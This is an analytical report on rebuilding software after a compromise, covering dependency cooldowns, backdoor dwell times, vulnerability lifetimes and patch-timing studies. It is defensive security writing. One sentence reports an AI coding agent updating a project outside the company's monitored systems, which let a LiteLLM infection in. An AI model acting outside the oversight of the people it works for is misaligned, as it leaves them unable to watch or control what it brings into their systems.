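A cooldown applies the idea of a cutoff date to everyday updates. In an example from Semgrep with made-up dates, a project uses LiteLLM 1.80.2. Version 1.80.6 came out three weeks ago, and a malicious 1.80.8 came out yesterday. The package manager would normally install 1.80.8, but a one-week cooldown makes it ignore releases less than seven days old and install 1.80.6 instead.

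Andrew Nesbitt, who surveyed these settings across package managers, distinguishes a fixed timestamp from a sliding window. With a fixed timestamp, as with a snapshot, installing six months from now gives the same result as installing today. A cooldown uses a sliding window, which moves forward each day, so the project keeps receiving updates with a constant delay.

William Woodruff made the best-known case for cooldowns in November 2025. He examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight were discovered less than a week after release. A 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one, according to a passage quoted in *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025). The exception must be xz, which took five weeks to discover. Woodruff called the sample very small and accepted that some attackers would get through, but he claimed that cooldowns would stop most of the highly visible attacks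 with many victims (quoted in Willison, 2025, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*).

Woodruff also noted that attackers may spend weeks or months preparing an attack, while the exploitation usually lasts hours or days before somebody stops it. His count covers only the exploitation, so it is more useful for deciding when to install an update than for rebuilding after a compromise.

GitHub, which runs the largest service that applies cooldowns automatically, reviewed 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and likewise found that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. It also acknowledged that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

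Cooldowns were still uncommon in early 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 projects, or 9%, adopted a cooldown. Seven days was by far the most common setting. Of the 75 projects that gave security as their only reason, 43 were responding to a warning from an automated checker, so many maintainers may have just accepted a tool's suggestion. Adoption grew fastest in March and April 2026, around the time of the axios attack on 31 March, but the researchers could not tell whether the attack caused the increase. No project gave up its cooldown altogether.

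Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. On 14 July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait after a release the default for Dependabot version updates, as announced in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Security updates are exempt.

A cooldown depends on knowing when a release was published, and some tools get this wrong. Nesbitt found that for one type of component, Dependabot uses the date of the code change instead of the publication date. Code written 100 days ago but published yesterday would therefore pass a seven-day cooldown. A rebuilder assembling an old snapshot could make the same mistake, so they should use the date on which the registry or distribution first offered the file.

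### If everyone waits

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait to install a new release rely on others to install it first, get hacked and raise the alarm. He argues that even if cooldowns work for individuals, they can't last as a sensible or moral system for everyone.

Whether cooldowns would still protect anyone if everybody waited depends on who finds the malicious code. In the discussion *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, where Woodruff posted as yossarian, participants pointed out that security companies scan new packages without waiting for victims. On PyPI, scanners regularly report malware that the registry then removes, although much of it is crude. A maintainer may also notice an unauthorised release from their own account. Both methods would still work if every user waited.

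Other discoveries depended on someone running the code. The xz backdoor was found because it slowed logins on one developer's machine. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a LiteLLM infection that began when an AI coding agent updated a project outside the company's monitored systems. People noticed it because of an unusual load on the machine, which they would not have seen if nobody had installed the release. If everyone adopted a cooldown, it would probably still work against crude credential theft but lose more of its value against code that scanners can't recognise.

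Paterson's alternative is an upload queue. A maintainer would still send a release to the registry, but the registry would hold it for some days before publishing it. During that time scanners could examine it, anyone could read the changes, volunteers could test it, and the registry could notify all the maintainers that a release was coming. A maintainer whose account had been hijacked would learn of the fake release before users received it. Everyone would get the same protection without configuring anything. Paterson suggests funding the queue by charging companies for a faster review.

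He cites Debian as a precedent, since packages there wait 2 to 10 days in unstable before they enter testing. But the xz backdoor spent eight days in unstable and entered testing without anyone noticing it. A queue gives people time to inspect a release, but also requiring maintainer approval would not have stopped this one, because the xz maintainers' account would have approved it.

### If the attacker waits too

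An attacker who knows that the target waits a week can write code that does nothing for a week. Participants in the discussion with Woodruff described an attacker who makes the code hard to recognise without running it and sets it to start after the usual cooldown. If defenders run packages on test machines with a false clock, the attacker can get the time from the internet instead. Datadog also expects patient attackers to delay execution as cooldowns spread.

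Attackers were already hiding from tests before cooldowns became popular. In Ohm and colleagues' collection, 41% of the packages checked some condition before going further, such as the operating system or the presence of another package. In the event-stream case, the attacker encrypted the malicious code and used the description of the targeted program as the key. The code could run only inside that program, so someone who installed the package elsewhere and watched it for a month would not have seen it run.

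The exemption for security fixes gives attackers another way around the delay. Insanitybit suggests that an attacker who controls a package could obtain a CVE number for an older version so that users rush to install the malicious one. On GitHub, a maintainer has to approve a security advisory, but an attacker can do that after taking over a maintainer's account or, as with xz, becoming a maintainer.

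Insanitybit's broader criticism is that Woodruff's ten attackers had no reason to plan for cooldowns, because few users had them. The eight-out-of-ten figure therefore describes past attacks, and attackers may adapt. Woodruff's side agreed that the sample was biased but replied that even half the effect would be worth having with so little downside. They also doubted that attackers could easily delay discovery, since popular packages attract attention quickly and unpopular ones give access to fewer victims.

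This defence is reasonable for an ordinary company worried about mass credential theft. It gives much less protection after a serious compromise, when the likely attacker has already shown some patience. One participant described a malicious maintainer, with unlimited time to act, as the "nightmare scenario". The participant guessed that there might be about one such case a year, compared with about ten compromised packages and a thousand packages with imitation names, but admitted to having no good numbers.

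### The backdoors missing from the count

These figures cover only backdoors that have been discovered. A backdoor planted in January 2025 can appear in a list compiled in December 2026 only if it was found within two years. Recent lists therefore understate dwell times, and the effect can be large.

Suppose that attackers planted one backdoor a month for two years, and that the true average dwell time is three years, with a constant chance of discovery. By the end of the two years, people would on average have found only six or seven of the 24, with an average dwell time of about seven months. Someone looking only at the discovered backdoors would think that a cutoff one year back was fairly safe, although more than two thirds of the 24 would still be undiscovered.

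The same problem affects Ohm and colleagues' measurement. Their collection includes packages published up to November 2019, and they last updated it in January 2020, so a package from late 2019 could appear only if someone exposed it within weeks. The true average time to exposure for that period was probably longer than the collection suggests, unless the bias from the mirrors outweighed this one.

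Statisticians can correct for missing long durations if they know the general shape of the distribution, but here that would mean assuming how common long-hidden backdoors are. Such backdoors are rare among the known cases, and the record doesn't show whether attackers seldom plant them or defenders seldom find them. An unused backdoor may produce no slow logins, strange network traffic or victims. Even Orion's backdoor apparently did very little on most infected machines, and FireEye found it only because the attackers used it against a security firm.

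Code becomes more trustworthy with age only to the extent that people keep examining it. The longest dwell time in the table, 1,216 days, is for a package that an attacker took over after its original developer abandoned it. Another package, jeilyfish, stole login keys from Windows machines for almost a year. Then somebody published a second package that depended on it, and within two weeks both were reported and deleted. Without the second package, jeilyfish might have stayed up much longer, and its age would have made it look safer.

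A version probably also gets less attention once most users have moved on to the next one. Scanners concentrate on new releases, and fewer people run the old version and notice odd behaviour. A five-year-old version may have been widely used for one year and hardly looked at for the next four. For the rebuilder, a version's time in wide use is therefore probably a better guide than its age to whether a backdoor would have been found. In the case of xz, though, a maintainer went back and checked the old changes one by one.

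Later discoveries also help only if someone checks the archive for them. When a registry deletes a malicious package, copies remain elsewhere, which is how Ohm and colleagues could collect the packages they studied. One npm package was still distributing a malicious component a day after the public warning because its developers had bundled a copy of it into their own release. A snapshot made during the few hours while a malicious release was live will keep that release indefinitely, so the rebuilder needs to compare the whole snapshot, including bundled copies, with every report published since the cutoff date.

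## Field evidence on vulnerabilities: how the exposure of an old copy grows

Accidental flaws in large open-source projects last about four years on average before anyone repairs them, so people keep finding flaws in an old copy long after its cutoff date. By the available measurements, about half of the flaws that people will eventually find in a copy become public within three years. The pace rose sharply in 2026, when AI systems began searching old code in bulk. Attackers exploit only about 1% of published flaws, but a frozen copy remains vulnerable to every exploited flaw it contains.

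### How long flaws survive

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, matched 5,914 CVE numbers from 11 open-source projects with the changes that fixed the flaws. The date of a fix is easy to look up, but the date a flaw entered the code usually has to be estimated. The researchers did this by finding the earlier changes that had last touched the lines around each fix and averaging their dates. When tested on 1,171 flaws whose origin people had already traced, the method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Estimates for single flaws were often wrong by years, so the researchers relied only on averages over at least 20 flaws.

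Flaws survived an average of 1,501 days, with a median of 1,078. The average varied a lot between projects. It was 758 days in Chromium (the basis of Google's Chrome browser), 1,733 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and 2,602 in OpenSSL (a widely used encryption library).

The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, the same constant-rate pattern used for dwell times above. If the pattern also holds for the flaws in a snapshot, the share fixed by *t* days after the cutoff date is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average lifetime. The table applies this formula to the measured averages and covers only flaws that somebody will eventually find.

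| Software | Average lifetime | Fixed after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 projects | 1,501 days | 22% | 52% | 70% |
| Chromium | 758 days | 38% | 76% | 91% |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 days | 19% | 47% | 65% |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 days | 13% | 34% | 50% |

Exposure grows fastest at first. Across all projects, 22% of the flaws come to light in the first year and another 18% in the fourth and fifth years combined. An old browser becomes dangerous much sooner than an old encryption library, so a single cutoff date for a whole operating system will be a poor choice for some components.

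The true curve may be flatter because the averages leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, just as the dwell times leave out undiscovered backdoors. It may also be steeper from now on if searches for flaws have become faster. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, another large study, found that half of the vulnerabilities it examined went unfixed for more than a year. That result is consistent with the table but much less precise.

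Among Linux kernel flaws with a known origin, the average age at repair rose by 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020. Four of the five longest-lived flaws with a known origin in any project were in the kernel, and each was about 5,000 days old, or more than 13 years.

Security certificates go out of date for the same reason. Help Net Security's *Week in review* describes work by Mariia Bakhtina's team at Masaryk University on products certified under two common security standards. Excluding smartcards, about 6 in 10 of the vulnerabilities the team matched to certified products became public after the certification date. A certificate for an archived version is therefore a poor guide to its known vulnerabilities today.

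An old copy also has flaws with no CVE number. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a kernel flaw that was introduced in 2015 and removed about a year later in a code cleanup that wasn't labelled as a security fix. Anyone who ran an older version and installed only security fixes would have kept the flaw. The automated testing tool syzkaller has led to more than 3,000 kernel fixes, and most of those bugs never received a CVE number.

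A vendor can also refuse to assign a CVE number to a flaw. Hackaday, a technology news site, reports on a flaw in Broadcom's WiFi software that has existed since at least 2010 and lets an attacker take over a router from the street. Broadcom quietly released an incomplete fix in 2018 and declined to assign a CVE, so someone comparing old router software with the CVE list would not find this flaw.

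### A count for one operating system

OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, has a vulnerability history detailed enough to count the fixes missing from copies of different ages. Ozment and Schechter published this history in their 2006 paper *Milk or Wine*. They started from version 2.3, released in May 1998, and collected every vulnerability reported over the next seven and a half years. They then searched the old source code by hand for the version in which each flaw first appeared and the version in which the developers fixed it.

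Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in version 2.3. One reason is that at least 61% of the lines in version 3.7, released seven years later, had not changed since 2.3. Installing the current version of an operating system therefore replaces much less of the code than you might expect from the version numbers.

The study's table of when flaws appeared and disappeared also shows what fixes a frozen copy of each old release would have lacked in November 2005, when the study ended. The last column counts the reported flaws that entered OpenBSD after the release, which a frozen copy would not have had.

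| Release | Approximate age in November 2005 | Reported flaws still in the copy | Later flaws escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 1 year | 8 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 3 years | 41 | 4 |
| 2.8 | 5 years | 72 | 17 |
| 2.3 | 7.5 years | 87 | 53 |

The three-year-old copy had 33 more known flaws than the one-year-old copy, and the five-year-old copy had another 31. By November 2005, the flaws in the last column were no reason to prefer an old copy, because the developers had fixed them in the current version. They would have been a reason earlier, when the current version still had them and nobody had reported them. The old copies presumably also lacked some newer flaws that were still unreported in November 2005.

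The counts for old copies are minimums because Ozment and Schechter left out flaws that affected only historical versions and combined closely related flaws reported within a few days of each other. However, they counted flaws in every part of the system, including parts that many users never switch on.

The numbers would be much larger for a present-day Linux distribution. Hackaday reports that OpenAI spent ten days in mid-October 2026 searching the Linux kernel for flaws, and that in that time other contributors patched more than 100 kernel bugs that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Ozment and Schechter found 140 flaws of all kinds in all of OpenBSD over seven and a half years. A five-year-old copy of Linux probably lacks thousands of security fixes.

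### New versions get a quiet period

A new release has its own mistakes, but people need time to find them. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs and operating systems. It used vulnerabilities that became public between 1999 and early 2008 and for which somebody had demonstrated a working attack. The median time from a release to its first such vulnerability was 110 days. In 62% of releases, the first vulnerability took longer to appear after the release than the second took to appear after the first.

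Ordinary bugs follow the opposite pattern, with users reporting them fastest just after a release. Clark and colleagues call the initial period a honeymoon. They argue that an attacker has to learn how a program works before finding the first flaw, and that later flaws are then easier to find. Their data do not rule out other explanations, such as the first discovery attracting more people to the same program.

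Even so, 77% of the first vulnerabilities also affected earlier versions. In those cases, people examining the new release found a flaw in older code. A frozen copy therefore becomes more exposed even if nobody examines it any more, because research on the current version keeps revealing flaws that both share.

The honeymoon makes it harder for the rebuilder to choose a cooldown or a recent cutoff. Waiting three months gives people time to notice a backdoor in a new release, but it uses up most of the median quiet period of 110 days. The measurements are old, and they record public disclosures by researchers, not break-ins. An attacker who automates the search may need much less time to become familiar with a new version.

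### Flaws that only a few people know

Some flaws go unpublished because the people who find them keep them secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined 207 exploits from a private collection covering 2002 to 2016. The exploits attacked zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's vendor did not know about when somebody found them. The study measured how long each vulnerability remained secret.

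The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. About a quarter lasted ten years or more and another quarter less than 18 months, according to The Intercept (2017). Severe flaws did not come to light faster than minor ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues likewise found that, within a project, different types of flaw survived about equally long. Someone rebuilding from an old copy therefore cannot assume that people found its worst flaws first and that only harmless ones remain.

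Ablon reported at Black Hat, a security conference, that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of secret vulnerabilities within a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives the risk of rediscovery in the first 90 days as less than 1%. A constant rate of 5.7% a year would give an average life of about 17 years, so this rate and the 6.9-year average life do not describe the same process. Ablon warned in the slides that the percentage depends heavily on the length of the interval.

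Others doubted RAND's average of 6.9 years. Brown of Exodus, a company that sells exploits, told Motherboard that in his experience an exploit stays secret for closer to one year on average and three at most. The disagreement matters for the choice of copy. If RAND's average is right and exploits become public at a constant rate, about half of those an attacker held five years ago are still secret, and many of them probably work on the current version too. Updating would then protect less against a well-equipped attacker than the number of fixes suggests. If Brown is right, nearly all those exploits are public by now, and the current version has fixes for them that the old copy lacks.

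The sample was small and came from a single unusual source. Lawfare also points out that the study measured how often a flaw became public, whereas critics of secrecy worry about how often another government finds the same flaw and keeps it secret.

The RAND study also identified flaws that it called zombies, which can be exploited in older versions of a program but not in the current one, because programmers changed the surrounding code for reasons unrelated to the flaw (*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*, 2017). Programmers can make such a change without knowing about the flaw, so there may be no CVE number and no security fix to apply to an old copy. An old copy is therefore exposed to some secret exploits that no longer work on newer versions, and nobody can count them.

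Rediscovery has probably become much faster since 2017. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, says it now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it used to find a few a year, Hackaday reported in November 2026. Project Zero currently publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, and will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. From January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing serious flaws and 45 days for others, because a flaw that one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone using another. Both changes will make flaws public sooner, so an old copy's exposure will grow faster.

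### Thousands disclosed, dozens exploited

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October 2026 batch. The previous record, set in September, was nearly 1,000, about ten times the normal monthly number. Hackaday quotes a count by the security firm Tenable that put the year's total above 4,000 with two months to go. Microsoft attributes the increase to the use of AI language models to search for vulnerabilities.

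After Microsoft's October batch, a copy of its products made just before the September batch therefore lacked about 2,400 published fixes. At the earlier rate, a copy would have taken about two years to fall that far behind. In 2026, a copy's age in months went from an inexact measure of its exposure to a poor one.

Most of these flaws have not led to known attacks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities it knows have been exploited. By the time of the October batch, it had added only 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities in 2026, about one for every 150 that Microsoft had fixed that year. The comparison is rough because CISA can also add flaws from earlier years. Across all software, VulnCheck had counted 100,000 CVEs published in 2026 by November and knew of exploitation for 1,363 of them, or 1.4%.

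Attackers ignore most flaws for practical reasons. To exploit many of them, an attacker must already have an account on the machine, or the machine must have unusual settings. Others crash a program without giving the attacker anything useful. An attacker with one reliable way in does not need others. The catalogues also miss attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws fixed in October.

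A low rate of exploitation is less reassuring for a frozen copy than for a machine patched every month, because the copy's unpatched flaws accumulate. Suppose each published flaw in a copy has a 1% chance of being exploited, independently of the others. The chance that attackers exploit at least one is about 10% with 10 flaws and 63% with 100.

An exploit for an old version also keeps working against every machine that still runs that version. In November 2026, attackers who had broken into Optimizely, a service for testing websites, redirected visitors with older iPhones and iPads to ready-made exploits for versions of Apple's system from 2018 to 2023. Few people still run those versions, which is why Hackaday found the choice odd, but anyone who had restored a device to a copy from 2022 would have been a suitable target.

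Attackers can also exploit a vulnerability before it is published. On 17 October, Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on, four days before the flaw was due to be published. In Garrity's figures for 2025, more than a quarter of exploited vulnerabilities were under attack on or before the day of publication. A fully updated machine is no better protected against attacks this early than an old copy with the same flaw.

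### Two flaws and the copies they affect

An old copy contains a newly published flaw only if the faulty code was added before the copy was made. Two serious flaws from late 2026 illustrate opposite outcomes.

CVE-2026-98432 is in the part of the Linux kernel that accepts new network connections. The kernel releases a piece of memory while another processor core may still be reading it. An attacker without an account on the machine can influence what the kernel does next by getting other data into that memory at the right moment. The flaw goes back to Linux 4.4, which came out in January 2016, so a copy from 2025, 2021 or 2017 is likely to have it. A copy old enough to predate the flaw would lack nearly eleven years of other fixes.

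The known attack is easier on newer software, however. It needs a program that accepts multipath TCP, a way of sending one connection over several networks at once. Programs built with version 1.24 (February 2025) or later of the Go programming language accept such connections by default where the kernel allows it. A server restored from a 2023 copy would still have the faulty kernel code, but its Go programs would not normally accept the connections the attack needs.

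Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) affects only OpenJDK 17.0.6 and later. OpenJDK is the usual software for running Java programs, and the flaw is in a fast routine it uses to decode Base64, a common text format. Malformed input can make the routine write 64 bytes where it should write at most two. Version 17.0.6 came out in January 2023, so a copy from 2021 does not have the flaw, but one from late 2023 does.

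Java4Shell also needs a recent server processor, such as Intel's Ice Lake or AMD's Zen 4. An organisation that replaces its hardware after a compromise and then restores its old software could therefore expose itself to the flaw, even if the same copy was not vulnerable to it on the old servers.

The same comparison applies to three other flaws published in October and November 2026. One is the PHP flaw that Amazon saw attackers trying to exploit, and another is in GitLab, a service for hosting source code. The third, SignDrop, gives an ordinary Windows user full control by abusing a security feature that Microsoft added in October 2025. The table assumes that each copy held a version that was current when the copy was made.

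| Flaw | Affected since | Copy from late 2025 | Copy from late 2023 | Copy from late 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-98432 (Linux) | Linux 4.4, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PHP2Shell (PHP) | PHP 5.4.0, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CVE-2026-110264 (GitLab) | GitLab 7.0, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Java4Shell (OpenJDK) | OpenJDK 17.0.6, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| SignDrop (Windows) | October 2025 | Yes | No | No |

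These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the proportions mean little, but they agree with the older studies, in which most newly found flaws also affected earlier versions. A rebuilder with a 2021 copy could rule out Java4Shell and SignDrop, but would still have to deal with the other three and everything else found between 2021 and 2026. Administrators can also reduce the risk from the Linux and PHP flaws by changing settings.

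### Could people run out of flaws to find?

Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities makes a program noticeably safer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla analysed vulnerability reports for four operating systems and could not rule out that people find flaws in a program at a constant rate for long periods. If so, each fix removes such a small share of the program's flaws that the next one is just as easy to find.

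Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, concluded that the supply of security flaws in a program seemed "practically inexhaustible". If that were true, nobody could do much to improve a program's security after its release. The post also gave a rule of thumb of one serious security flaw per 3,000 lines of code in ordinary commercial software.

Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly to test Rescorla's claim on a system whose developers worked hard at security. Reports of flaws that had been in version 2.3 from the start fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and a statistical test confirmed the decline. They also criticised the database Rescorla used because it often omitted older affected versions, which made flaws look newer than they were.

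They then fitted a model from reliability engineering and estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which implies a total of about 130. The blog's rule of thumb gives about 3,400 for the 10.1 million lines of version 2.3. Both estimates are shaky, and OpenBSD's developers had already audited their code more carefully than most. But the difference matters, because the 87 flaws found by 2005 would be two thirds of the total on the first estimate and less than 3% on the second.

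Reports may also have declined because fewer people were looking for vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they could not measure effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, later found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla and Tomcat rose and fell with the number of people committing them. A count of fixes may therefore reflect how many people are making them more than how many vulnerabilities remain.

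Later studies give some support to both sides. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD history to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox history. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable over time, although developers were not necessarily writing safer new code.

Alexopoulos and colleagues considered two explanations for why flaws have been getting older by the time people fix them. Programmers might be introducing fewer new flaws, which would leave mostly old ones to find, or they might be introducing flaws at the same rate while the code as a whole ages. The researchers thought the second explanation more likely, because a drop in new flaws should have changed the shape of the distribution of lifetimes, and the shape did not change. But they also found that flawed code was younger than the average line, and that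 in some projects, such as Chromium, the difference was growing. This suggests that some old parts of a program do become free of flaws.

Code may also look clean only until somebody searches it in a new way. In 2017 a researcher reported a batch of flaws in the Linux kernel's USB code that he had found by fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program large amounts of odd input. He reported another batch in 2019, and a different team then used a new tool to find more in already extensively tested versions. The PHP flaw of October 2026 relies on a trick that another researcher first described in 2004. OpenAI's ten-day search of the kernel reproduced 1,700 bugs in code that experts and automated tools had been examining for decades. These findings are hard to reconcile with a nearly empty stock of undiscovered flaws, at least in the kernel.

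The overlap between independent searches would be better evidence of how many flaws can be found than the number each search finds. If two teams each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, there are probably around 200 that they could find. If only one is the same, there are probably nearer 10,000. RAND's low rate of rediscovery suggested a large total, although people who search in different places will also find few of the same flaws. Anthropic expects different models to increasingly find the same flaws. If they do, either the number they can find is limited or the models search in similar ways.

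If the stock of vulnerabilities is small, an old copy with all later fixes added would be nearly free of them, and possibly safer than the current version, because it would have years of repairs and no new code. An old copy without the fixes would be much worse, because it would lack most of the progress from those repairs. This is probably true of some small, stable components.

If the stock of flaws is very large, an attacker who can find them on their own will get into both the old copy and the current version. Going back to the old copy therefore adds little risk from that attacker, and it excludes more hidden backdoors. Fixes would still be worth adding to protect against attackers who can't find flaws themselves.

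## Models of the trade-off, with worked numbers

Researchers have modelled parts of the choice between old and new software since at least 2002, mostly to decide how long to delay updates on machines in everyday use. Their results give some support to installing only security fixes, and very little to leaving a copy unpatched for years. Someone rebuilding after a compromise also has to count the backdoors that an older copy would exclude. A simple model can include the risks from both backdoors and unpatched vulnerabilities, and its result depends mainly on how fast people discover backdoors and how many unpublished flaws the attacker can find.

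### When the fix itself may be bad

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, asked when an administrator should install a security patch that might break the system. They assumed that the risk of a bad patch falls over time, as other users install it and report problems, while the risk of a break-in rises as attack tools spread. Under their rule, the administrator should patch on the first day *t* when

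p_fail(*t*) × (cost of recovering from a bad patch) + (cost of installing it) ≤ p_breach(*t*) × (cost of recovering from a break-in)

Here p_fail(*t*) is the chance that a patch is bad even though nobody has reported a problem by day *t*, and p_breach(*t*) is the chance that leaving the machine unpatched leads to a break-in.

To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had released no patch for 24 of them. They had patched the other 112, but later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the problems came to light within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days, and three of the replacement patches were also faulty. The researchers could not estimate p_breach, which differs between sites, so they suggested waiting either 10 or 30 days, the points after which new reports of bad patches became noticeably rarer. Shostack, a co-author,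 later said that they had not compared how severe the defects were.

Suppose a break-in costs five times as much as a bad patch, and installing a patch costs almost nothing. On the first day, 18% of patches are bad, so patching immediately makes sense only if the chance of a break-in is at least 3.6%. After 17.5 days, only 10 of the 102 patches not yet found to be faulty are bad, and the threshold falls to 2%.

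The paper claims that the total risk is lowest where the curves for bad patches and break-ins cross, which is not true in general. For example, let the expected cost of a bad patch be 10e^(−*t*/10) on day *t*, and the expected cost of break-ins up to that day be 0.1*t*. The curves cross on about day 17, but their sum is lowest on day 23. Until day 23, each extra day of waiting lowers the first cost by more than it raises the second.

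"Bad" in this study means defective. Users notice a patch that crashes their machines, but attackers try to hide backdoors, so waiting probably reduces the risk of a malicious patch much more slowly than the risk of a defective one. Beattie and colleagues also remarked that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, the same objection Paterson later made to cooldowns.

Ioannidis, Pym and Williams built a related economic model for large organisations, in which the arrival of a patch disturbs both confidentiality and availability. A hospital might value the two differently, since a broken patch could stop treatment, while a break-in could expose patient records.

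### The debate after SolarWinds

*SolarWinds and the Challenges of Patching* (Massacci, Jaeger and Peisert, 2021) is a debate, published after the SolarWinds attack, about whether customers should install updates at all. It contains no formal model, but its list of Orion versions shows how the same decision can help against one danger and make no difference to another.

The SUNBURST backdoor in Orion arrived with hotfix 5 for version 2019.4 in March 2020. Customers who stayed on hotfix 4, from February, did not have it. Hotfix 5 changed nine of Orion's 38 products, so customers who used none of the nine had little need to update. But staying on hotfix 4 did not protect them from SUPERNOVA, separate malware that attackers installed through an accidental flaw in Orion. Every version on the list before the hotfixes of December 2020 had that flaw.

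Massacci argued for a legal "right to stay unpatched". One of his reasons was that researchers find vulnerabilities in the latest versions, and an old enough version may not contain the faulty code. His example was a flaw found in the web server Tomcat in 2014, which a 2011 revision did not have. Data from Clark and colleagues suggest that such cases are a minority.

Jaeger replied that updates also remove flaws that customers don't know about, and that the attackers could just as well have put their code into a major release. He had learned from vendors that they deliberately mix repairs with new features to make it harder for attackers to see which flaw an update fixes. This also makes it harder for a rebuilder to extract the repair. The two agreed that installing updates and ignoring them are both gambles.

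### Update rules tested on espionage campaigns

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, tested different update rules against real attacks. They used more than 500 public reports to list 352 campaigns by 86 advanced persistent threats between 2008 and January 2020. The security industry uses that term for skilled attackers who pursue chosen targets over long periods.

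The researchers then reconstructed, month by month, which versions of five products an organisation would have had under each rule. The products were Microsoft Office 2016, Adobe's Acrobat Reader, Flash Player and Air, and Oracle's software for running Java programs. About 70 campaigns had exploited flaws in at least one of them. The table gives the share of these campaigns that could have succeeded at some point in the 12 years. Most reports give only the month of an attack, so the table gives two figures. The lower one applies if any update in that month came before the attack, and the higher one if it came after.

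| Update rule | Updates installed | Campaigns that could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every new version, immediately | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every new version, after 1 month | 357 | 58–64% |
| Only when a CVE is published, after 1 month | 44 | 61–67% |
| Every new version, after 3 months | 350 | 72–75% |
| Only when a CVE is published, after 3 months | 44 | 74–76% |
| Every new version, after 7 months | 337 | 86–88% |
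| Only when a CVE is published, after 7 months | 44 | 85–86% |

An organisation that needs a month to test updates therefore loses very little by installing only the roughly 12% that fix published vulnerabilities. Each update it skips is one fewer chance to bring in a backdoor. But the 44 updates in the study were complete new versions, so the result does not show that an old version with backported fixes would do as well.

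*Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (Massacci and Di Tizio, 2023), a shorter article on the same data, concludes that software updates are not the way to get more security. The data support this only in part. More than half of the campaigns exploited no software flaw and relied mostly on deceptive emails, so no choice of software version would have stopped them. However, 77% of the campaigns that exploited flaws used at least one that was already public. Lengthening the update delay from one month to seven raised the share of possible successes from around 60% to more than 80%. A copy left unpatched for three years would presumably do worse.

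Of the vulnerabilities that the groups first exploited after publication, about one in ten went unused for more than a year, and one in twenty for more than two years. A rebuilder therefore can't assume that a flaw is harmless just because nobody exploited it in its first year.

The study probably overstates how many campaigns would succeed, because it treats each campaign as active from its first appearance until 2020. It also ignores the possibility of malicious updates. Only five of the 352 campaigns came in through a compromised supplier, but the list includes only discovered attacks. Massacci and Di Tizio reply that even skilled attackers eventually get noticed, citing SolarWinds and Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. However, we can't infer from those two cases how many attacks remain undiscovered.

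### Why fixing your own versions can fail

Some programmers try to keep out malicious updates by pinning components, which means requiring one exact version of each. A component is "floating" if the project accepts a range of versions, because the package manager can then install a newer one automatically. Most projects pin only the components they chose themselves, not the many others that those components bring in.

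*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulates the effect of pinning direct dependencies in 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects on GitHub. It works out what npm would have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, first with each project's actual rules and then with every direct dependency pinned. It assumes that nobody updated the pinned versions by hand during the year.

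Pinning barely changed the average number of floating dependencies per project, from 432 to 428, while the average number of components with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.1 to 2.7. The effect on floating dependencies varied with project size. According to the fitted equation, pinning leaves a project of 50 dependencies with about 17% fewer floating ones, but a project of 2,000 with about 13% more. Pinning makes no difference at 498 dependencies, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that large.

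Pinning can backfire because of how npm resolves version conflicts. Suppose a project and one of its components both need a text parser. If both accept a range of versions, npm can usually install one version for both. If the project pins version 1.2.0 and the component needs 1.3 or later, npm installs both versions. Each version brings its own dependencies, which can still update automatically, so an attacker has more places to deliver a malicious update. Most other package managers allow only one version, so pinning there would cause more conflicts but would not add unpinned dependencies this way.

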